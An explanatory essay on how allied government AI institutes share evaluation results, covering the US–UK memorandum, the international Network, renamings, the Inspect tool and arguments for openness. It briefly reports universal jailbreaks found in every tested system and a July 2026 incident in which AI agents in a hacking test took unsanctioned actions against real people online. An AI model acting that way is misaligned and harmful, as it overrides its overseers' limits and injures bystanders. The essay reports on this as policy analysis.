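# Sharing AI safety results among allied governments' AI institutes

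## What government AI institutes test and what they can share

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. Since 2024, the institutes have agreed to share methods, findings and staff with one another. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

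Testing can leave an institute with a hard decision about whom to tell. Suppose its staff are examining a model due for release in three weeks, and they find that it can break into software that hospitals use, or that a simple trick gets it to help with a pathogen it should refuse to discuss. They have to tell the developer, since nobody else can fix the fault. An allied government whose hospitals use the same software would also want to know, as would outside researchers who could check the finding. But anyone who read a full account of the trick could use it, and a hostile intelligence service that learned only that the model has the ability would know which model is worth stealing.

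### What the institutes test

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, roughly the most capable models at any given time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledges that the term is contested, and the UK institute's remit also includes narrower systems that could do serious harm. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use those models over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

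Safeguards are protections that developers add against misuse. Some are built in by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate filters that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block any that look dangerous.

An evaluation is a systematic attempt to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described a sequence that runs from cheap tests to expensive ones. Automated question sets come first and give a broad but shallow picture of what a model knows. Human experts use the results to decide which areas to probe, then try to draw out dangerous abilities or break the model's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. In uplift studies, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. In agent evaluations, they give the model tools and a long task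 to work on largely alone.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes several such tests. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, and had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them for comparison. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and a model first beat the biologists in 2024. In an uplift study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet alone. These scores are now old, but to run such a study an institute has to work out which steps of a dangerous procedure are hard for an amateur and what a correct answer to each looks like, and that knowledge is sensitive whichever model is tested.

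Tests of safeguards measure how much effort it takes to get past them. UK AISI's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a model's protections across many kinds of harmful request. By the end of 2025, they had found one in every system they tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Of two models released six months apart, one took about 40 times as much expert time to break as the other. That comparison concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so it is weak evidence about protections against other kinds of misuse.

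In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. The testers may see a version that is never offered to customers. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that UK AISI can switch off a developer's misuse filters to measure what the model can do without them. UK AISI does not certify anything as safe based on these tests, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

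### Why governments set up the institutes, and on what terms

In 2023 the companies that built the most advanced AI systems also ran most of the evaluations of them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The UK government gave this as a reason for creating a state body. A second, narrower reason was that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge, and a government cannot give a private evaluator unrestricted access to what it knows about weapons.

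The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies and agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. A UK government press release presented the agreement as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge their own models. Britain launched its AI institute at the summit. US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American one on 1 November, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* by the think tank CSIS.

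The chair's statement from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), contains two ideas of who should receive the results that are hard to reconcile. Governments were to work on testing with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They also planned to share the outcomes with countries where a model would be deployed, wherever they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". For a model sold worldwide, those countries make up most of the world. The session's list of participants includes no Chinese government body or company.

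The summit produced no power to compel companies. The think tank IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical bodies without regulatory powers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* acknowledged that the British institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems, but the only access it could offer Parliament was what companies had pledged. Three years later, in August 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that UK AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, which only the United States could match. Sandle, who reported the interview, notes that all of this access still rests on voluntary agreements.

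Voluntary access can still be extensive, but it has gaps. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained.

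The American arrangement is also voluntary. The Trump administration asks companies to give it previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

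The European Union is the exception. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to obtain access for these evaluations and to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

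Because companies give institutes access voluntarily, an institute that shares something a company wanted kept quiet may find it harder to get the next model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes the problem more generally: institutes need close relations with the leading companies to see their models at all, but those relations carry a risk of capture and reduce the willingness to pursue tougher enforcement. Governments can also interrupt access. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

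### What there is to share

"Safety results" here means any finding, method or tool that helps people measure or reduce an AI system's risks. Institutes exchange these results under a US–UK memorandum, other bilateral agreements and a ten-member network. Much of the disagreement over who should receive them arises because people have different material in mind, so it helps to separate methods and tools, findings about a particular model, access to the model itself, and reports of incidents and threats.

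Methods and tools are the easiest to share. UK AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. A new institute that adopts it saves months of engineering, and its results become easier to compare with those of other users. Test questions are harder to share. UK AISI keeps details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation, because a developer that had the questions could train its model on them, and the score would then measure very little. Tests on the most dangerous subjects carry a further risk, because a good test of whether a model can guide somebody through making a weapon contains much of that guidance. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves out the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason.

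An institute might find that a particular model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, or that its filters fail against a certain kind of request. Partners can use such a finding at once, to warn power grid operators or to delay putting the model into government offices. Sharing can also spare companies duplicate work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing AI, points out that companies will not want to arrange access separately for every institute or go through repeated evaluations that yield the same evidence. But the same findings would show a hostile reader which models are worth attacking and where they are weak. Jailbreaks are the extreme case, because the finding itself is nearly all an attacker needs until the developer fixes the fault.

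The UK has been fairly closed about its testing. UK AISI tested more than 30 systems in its first two years and shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists national security partners and "international counterparts" as recipients. In December 2025, the public received aggregated trends that avoided comparing specific models or developers. The list of models under test is also confidential. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had provided early access, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the matter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

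Access to the model itself lets a partner check the first institute's findings and look for problems that institute did not think to test for. The developer usually controls this access, so an institute that wants an ally to have it must ask the company. Access is also the most dangerous thing to share. Someone with access to a model that can find software flaws can use it to find them, perhaps with the filters off, whereas a report only tells its reader that the model has this ability. Each additional tester also adds accounts and machines that an intruder might break into. The risk depends heavily on the kind of access. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix that matches types of access to the risks they carry.

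Incident and threat reports describe what has already gone wrong, or what attackers are trying. UK AISI had to write one about an incident in its own testing. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its hacking tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute notified GitHub, the software platform where much of this happened, and worked with it to warn the users concerned. It also contacted other affected parties, began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved, and approached the non-profit evaluator METR about an independent review. It published a public account in August. In October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) described the institute's security changes so that others doing similar work could copy them.

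Other evaluators had good reason to read both, because open internet access and disabled filters were common in such tests and the same thing could have happened to them. An attacker could also learn from a detailed report, mainly which approaches nearly worked and what stopped them. In this case the most important defence was a human reviewer who refused to approve malicious code, and publishing that fact probably helps defenders more than attackers. The balance would be different for a report on an unrepaired flaw.

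### The question and four answers

Sharing safety results more widely makes them useful to more people, but some results also help people build or misuse powerful AI. The spread of that ability to more countries, firms or individuals is called capability diffusion. One possible solution is a restricted circle, a fixed group whose members share material with one another and withhold it from others. The central question is whether it can bring the safety benefits of openness while slowing capability diffusion.

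There are four main answers to who should receive safety results:

- **Everyone:** institutes should publish their safety results for anybody to use, and secrecy should need a specific justification.
- **Allies:** a fixed group of trusted governments should share sensitive results freely among themselves and keep them from the rest of the world.
- **One nation first:** the government of the country where a model was built should examine it before any ally does, a position whose stated reason Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes as "Because they're American companies".
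- **Rivals too:** governments should share at least some safety work with states they compete with, China included.

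## The US–UK memorandum, other bilateral agreements and the ten-member network

The agreements the institutes work under come closest to the idea of sharing among allies, but none of them obliges an ally to share anything. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed an early one, a memorandum of understanding, on 1 April 2024. Governments use such memoranda to record what they intend to do, usually without creating legal obligations.

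### The memorandum of April 2024

The UK government published a summary note, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a day after the signing. The note covers only "key elements", so the memorandum itself may contain terms that the note omits. Two weeks later, Donelan gave Parliament the same list of activities in a statement, published as *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

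The first item on the list is a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods and infrastructure used to run the tests. Without this, the two institutes' scores may differ only because they used different settings.

The institutes also intend to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Because anyone can already use such a model, neither institute needs a company's permission to share confidential information with the other, but the results come too late to affect the decision to release it. The summary does not rule out joint tests of unreleased models, but it does not commit the institutes to any.

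The memorandum also covers joint technical research, intended to add to scientific knowledge of frontier models and bring the two countries' AI safety policies closer together. The institutes agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges. These may be among the more useful items if they happen, because much evaluation skill, such as knowing how to get a model to show its full ability, is hard to pass on in a written report.

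Under the memorandum's broadest term, the institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and contracts. The contractual limit matters because if a company's terms for early access forbid disclosure to third parties, UK AISI can't pass a finding to its American counterpart without the company's permission. A developer could therefore block the sharing of the findings an ally would most want without either government departing from the memorandum.

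In the U.S. Department of Commerce's more expansive announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries agreed to share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. The partnership took effect immediately. Both governments also committed to building similar partnerships with other countries and to working on international standards for safety testing.

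The published terms are not binding, and their verbs are "intend", "explore" and "remain committed". They do not require the institutes to share findings, and they include no list of what one institute must report to the other and no deadline for reporting. There is no classification scheme, so the summary does not specify how to mark a sensitive finding, who in the other government may read it or whether the recipient may pass it on. There is also no procedure for disputes, so an institute that is refused a result can only ask again or ask a minister to do so.

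If British testers found that an unreleased American model could break into software used by hospitals in both countries, the published terms would allow them to warn the US government, as long as their contract with the developer did too, but would not require it. They would almost certainly want to give the warning. Cases where the two governments' interests differ are harder, because the memorandum contains no commitment that either side could hold the other to.

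This looseness has some advantages. A treaty would have taken far longer to agree, and it would have had to specify what to exchange in a field where the tests keep changing. A binding duty to share might also have achieved less than it seems to promise, because with the same exception for contracts, companies would still decide much of what the two countries share.

### From the Seoul statement to a network of ten

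A wider and looser agreement followed on 21 May 2024, when leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They based their cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity" and said it "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets. They also announced an ambition to form an international network of "key partners".

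Few of the signatories had much in place to connect at that point. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, pointed to institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, and to a safety unit inside the EU's AI Office. The statement served partly to encourage governments to build more.

The network's members are not quite the same as the Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed and were potential members, but in September 2024 Raimondo and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed Kenya as the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy are still represented indirectly through the EU.

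The resulting group ("the Network") has ten members. Four of them belong to Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other six are the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country outside the Network, although its ministers joined the AI Seoul Summit's broader *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) a day after the leaders' statement. Because most Network members are outside Five Eyes, a government can't decide who may see secrets from Network membership alone.

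The Network held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as its first chair. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, published part of the members' joint mission statement in a fact sheet titled *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. In the statement, the members describe a forum for technical expertise "from around the world" and hope to spread AI's benefits to countries at every stage of development. They chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. Governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and material used for fraud. The US, British and Singaporean institutes had also run a first joint test, on an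 open-weight model from Meta.

None of this required much secrecy. The members agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, which is hard to reconcile with tests whose questions have to stay private. The same fact sheet announced a new American taskforce for the sensitive work. It would test models for dangers in areas such as nuclear, biological and cyber security, drawing on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, among others. The taskforce was solely a US government body, and one of its purposes was to maintain American leadership in AI. The United States therefore discussed methods with nine partners from the start, but organised its national security testing at home.

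The Network's directors met again in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a major machine-learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives of nine members, all but Kenya. By then the Network had completed a third joint test, on AI agents, and Australia and Canada had led work on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content.

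In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work. But they could not agree how much to disclose when a full account might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The Seoul statement, a year and a half earlier, had left the matter to whatever the signatories thought "appropriate". The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share and what to withhold among the open questions.

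The Network returned to the subject in Seoul in July 2026, when it also completed its first best-practice document. The Network's Canadian member published a paper arguing for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but "selective disclosure" of the results. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadians would withhold jailbreak techniques and data sets on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. That is a sensible limit on publication, but it is only one member's proposal, and it leaves open whether the ten members should show one another what they withhold from the public.

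### What the new names changed

Within a ten-month period in 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names. Officials gave different reasons for each change, and the mandates changed by different amounts.

Britain was the first to rename its institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said its work "won't change".

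The UK institute's remit narrowed, at least on paper. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the newspaper that the narrower remit could leave a range of harms unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethical considerations.

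The UK institute was moving closer to the defence establishment just as AI companies were selling to it. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could clear military systems before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators kept at a distance from industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name.

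Kyle (2025) answered part of the criticism in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He explained that other teams in the department were handling bias, and that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He still counted the possibility that AI models could cause harm themselves, without any malicious user, among the risks that the country could not ignore. So for the material that allies are most likely to exchange, the British change was mostly one of emphasis.

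The American change went further. Announcing CAISI on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the institute's tasks. It also directs CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

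Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation disagreed, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the core mission with bipartisan support.

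The task list gives some support to both readings. It still includes testing for dangerous capabilities, which is the main thing the institutes have to share. But it also tells CAISI to protect American firms from foreign regulation, which is awkward because CAISI sits in a network with the EU, whose AI Office can fine American developers. If CAISI gave the Network an unflattering finding about an American model, European regulators might in principle use it against the company, so CAISI has a reason to be careful about what it shares.

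CAISI's position has since become less settled. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Allies that used to deal with a technical agency may now find that officials above it make the decisions. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) could give the work a more secure legal basis by establishing a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in statute.

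The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the Network's new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology. The trade news service MLex emphasised the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Several members, including the Canadian and Singaporean institutes, still have "safety" in their own names.

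The national bodies and the Network moved in different directions, which may matter more for sharing. UK AISI drew closer to the police, the military and the intelligence services, so more of what it learns is likely to be sensitive. The Network concentrated on the science of measurement, much of which its members can publish. A growing number of findings are therefore too sensitive for a ten-member forum, and governments have to exchange them elsewhere.

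### The technology deal of September 2025

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the two countries' AI institutes, CAISI and UK AISI.

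In a short clause of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments describe a shared mission to promote "secure AI innovation". The institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and exchange staff. The wording on staff exchanges is a little firmer than in 2024, when the institutes were only going to explore them. But the clause has no equivalent of the 2024 promises to run a joint test and share information across all the institutes' activities.

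This time the full text is public. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can leave by giving notice, and if the two can't agree on a date, the exit takes effect after 180 days. The memorandum also provides for a ministerial working group and yearly reviews of progress, neither of which appears in the summary of the 2024 memorandum.

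The deal also ties the institutes to trade, because it becomes operative only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted "substantial progress" in trade talks before it could resume. British officials attributed the suspension to American demands for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

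Talks restarted in February 2026 but had only partly revived by late October. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes continuing deadlock over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Restrictions on American farm products had also contributed to the original breakdown. These disputes over tax and food held up a clause about AI testing.

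The damage to the institutes' daily work was probably smaller than this suggests. The deal did not change existing agreements, so its suspension did not by itself affect the 2024 memorandum. A separate White House request interrupted British access to new models in September 2026. Long-term access remains uncertain because, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, the unpublished US framework leaves it unclear whether companies may share models with foreign governments at all.

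### Canada and the Five Eyes channel

Britain's agreement with Canada deals more directly with sensitive findings. The two countries announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, a few weeks after the September interruption. The renewal announcement does not link the two events.

The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets priorities in standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. The two countries will develop compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will again "explore" staff exchanges, along with coordinated evaluations. Their plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" is new.

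This partly fills the gap on classified material in the 2024 US–UK summary. Five Eyes governments already exchange secrets, so the institutes would not have to set up a secure channel or decide from scratch who may read what is sent through it. They could discuss methods openly in the Network and use the intelligence channel for reports on matters such as an unfixed weakness in a widely used model.

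Under this arrangement, institute researchers without security clearance may be unable to read reports about their own field, and once a finding enters an intelligence system, it can be hard to release to the engineers who need to fix the fault. The arrangement also excludes Japan, South Korea, France and the other Network members outside Five Eyes, some of which have capable institutes. The announcement does not specify whether the United States, Australia and New Zealand would see what Britain and Canada send each other.

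| Agreement and parties | Date | What the parties share | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum | 1 April 2024 | Evaluation methods, research, and information within the limits of law and contracts; staff exchanges to explore | No binding terms in the published summary |
| UK–Canada partnership | May 2024; renewed 13 October 2026 | Findings on capabilities and risks, evaluation methods, and sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels | No binding terms announced |
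| Seoul Statement of Intent (ten countries and the EU) | 21 May 2024 | Information about models, evaluations and data sets, "as appropriate" | No, a statement of intent |
| The Network (nine countries and the EU) | November 2024; new name December 2025 | Testing methods, best practices and joint tests | No binding terms announced |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal | 18 September 2025; suspended December 2025, partly revived in 2026 | Measurement practices, standards work, understanding of model capabilities, and staff | No, the text rules it out |

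## The case for publishing safety results to everyone

The institutes' agreements let each member decide how much to disclose. People who favour openness want publication to be the default, so that an institute would have to justify whatever it keeps secret. Companies can't use a safety technique they don't know about, and outsiders often catch mistakes that the original testers missed. The public also needs a way to check claims by governments and companies that a model is safe or too dangerous to release.

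### Bostrom's distinction between safety and capabilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguished several things an AI developer can be open about, including its source code, its scientific findings, its safety techniques and what its systems can do. He judged openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not lead to too much openness about the others.

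If a developer keeps its system secret, outsiders can't help to make it safer or more powerful. Bostrom suggests that safety would gain more from their help, for two reasons. First, developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because they get less objective feedback on it. A team that overrates its model's programming ability finds out when the code fails to run, but a team that overrates its model's safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. Second, safety benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it, so disinterested outsiders are likely to put a larger share of their effort into it than a company would.

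Bostrom allows an exception for an unusually altruistic and careful group, which might lose focus if it included others. He adds that most groups will believe they fit this description, whether or not they do. An institute tempted to keep its safety research private because it trusts its own judgement should probably be wary of that reason.

He is much less keen on openness about code and science. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks, which leaves it less freedom to slow down. If making a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, while one whose rivals are only weeks behind may lose the lead to somebody less careful. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

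Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public see what is coming and prepare for it. But he cites a simple model in which developers race harder when they can see one another's progress, even if nothing they disclose helps anyone build a better system.

The institutes produce both safety techniques and information about capabilities. A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers is a safety technique, and Bostrom's case for publishing it is strong. A finding that an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack is information about capabilities, so his argument gives only qualified support for publishing it. Publishing a technique also doesn't ensure that developers use it, since a developer in a close race may ignore a free safety method that slows its product down.

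### Inspect and the people who use it

UK AISI took the open approach in May 2024, when it released its evaluation software, Inspect. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, hoped it would become "a building block for AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*.

A test in AISI's *Inspect* has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions and the correct answers or marking guidance. The solver controls how the model works on each question, for example in a single reply or by using tools over many steps. The scorer marks the result. Inspect also logs every run, so anyone with the files can repeat a test on another model or check the log for marking errors.

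Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that converting its tests for partners who used other systems had been "quite painful". Apollo also thought evaluators should solve common problems together, such as building secure environments for AI agents. However, it expected to have less control over the software's design, and thought it might wait longer for new features and need weeks to move its existing tests.

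The evaluator METR has built a platform on top of Inspect. According to UK AISI, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by June 2026, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made tests. In the United States, CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. CAISI's staff also reran GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, and got the same score DeepSeek had published, which helped them rule out errors in their own set-up. They could do this because they had the questions and DeepSeek's recommended settings.

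Groups that share software may all inherit the same flaw, a concern Bostrom raised about AI systems themselves. A bug in Inspect could distort results at several institutes at once, though with so many users, someone is also more likely to find it.

UK AISI went further in June 2026 by publishing its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the infrastructure that supports the tests. It covers how to isolate untrusted code, manage access to companies' models and run very large open-weight models. The institute wanted other evaluators to be able to set up serious testing "without starting from zero".

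hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* mentions an internal UK AISI package of jailbreaking techniques, written to plug into Inspect, so outsiders can have the framework without the attacks. Keeping the attacks private seems sensible, since a new institute still gets most of the engineering and an attacker gets very little. But two institutes that use the same framework with different private attacks may reach different conclusions about the same safeguards, and neither could easily work out why.

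### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's public *Frontier AI Trends Report* contained results rather than tools, but it did not compare named models or include the private test questions. A member of Parliament could cite it to argue that AI was becoming more dangerous in biology, though it would not help a hospital choosing between two models find out which had the weaker safeguards.

The institute has been more specific about some other models. It named two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, when it published a comparison of their hacking abilities with those of closed models. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI published the results, including the finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

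Access probably explains much of the difference. An institute that criticises a closed model might lose its chance to test the next one, a risk it does not run with open-weight models. The public therefore learns least about the unreleased models that institutes have the most privileged access to, which is roughly the opposite of what supporters of openness want.

### The Alignment Project

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists to pay outside researchers to do this work. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

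OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. Its *Advancing independent research AI alignment* gives a reason close to Bostrom's: making very advanced AI safe and beneficial "cannot be achieved by any single organization". It adds that some alignment research needs access to frontier models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. Publishing results does not solve that problem, although the fund offers some computing power with its grants.

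The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Australia's AI Safety Institute. CAISI is not listed.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and the project funded 60. Those 60 are spread across eight countries, according to a UK government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most grants fall between £50,000 and £1 million. One team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. An attacker seems unlikely to find a use for work like this, so there is little reason to keep it secret.

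Another grant shows the spillover Bostrom worried about. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose outcomes are easier to predict, which could help developers steer a model towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, publishing the safety result would also help people build more powerful models.

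The fund's publication terms are looser than one might expect from its purpose. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* does not require grantees to publish, and it leaves the detailed conditions to a funding agreement that each grantee signs. Companies that apply face additional terms set by the funders. Applicants do have to explain how they will disseminate their findings, share them with "key stakeholders" or put them into practice, and assessors consider the answer. Grantees also send a final report to the project's team.

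The project's future is uncertain. In February 2026 UK AISI promised to open a second round that summer. On the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, AISI later listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI did not become a research funder at all, because they want its technical staff to concentrate on work that others can't do.

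### What secret results cost

When an institute keeps a result secret, other researchers can't try to replicate it. Replication matters a good deal in AI testing because a score can depend on the tools a model had, how long it worked and how the testers phrased the task. CAISI could check its DeepSeek set-up against a published score, but nobody outside UK AISI and its partners can do the same with a private biology test. A mistake in that test's marking scheme may therefore affect results for years.

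Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting how testers interpret their results. Testers can measure accurately and still misjudge what a result means, for example by assuming that a model that answers questions about a virus well would be much help in a laboratory. A virologist outside the institute might notice the mistake, but only after seeing the questions or a good description of them.

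The public also loses a basis for judging decisions. If UK AISI finds a serious danger and the developer disagrees, the institute's main option is persuasion. A minister who called for a delay without publishing any evidence would be asking people to take the government's word over the company's. People also have little to go on when a release goes ahead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but the public can't tell from that total how serious they were or whether the developers fixed them.

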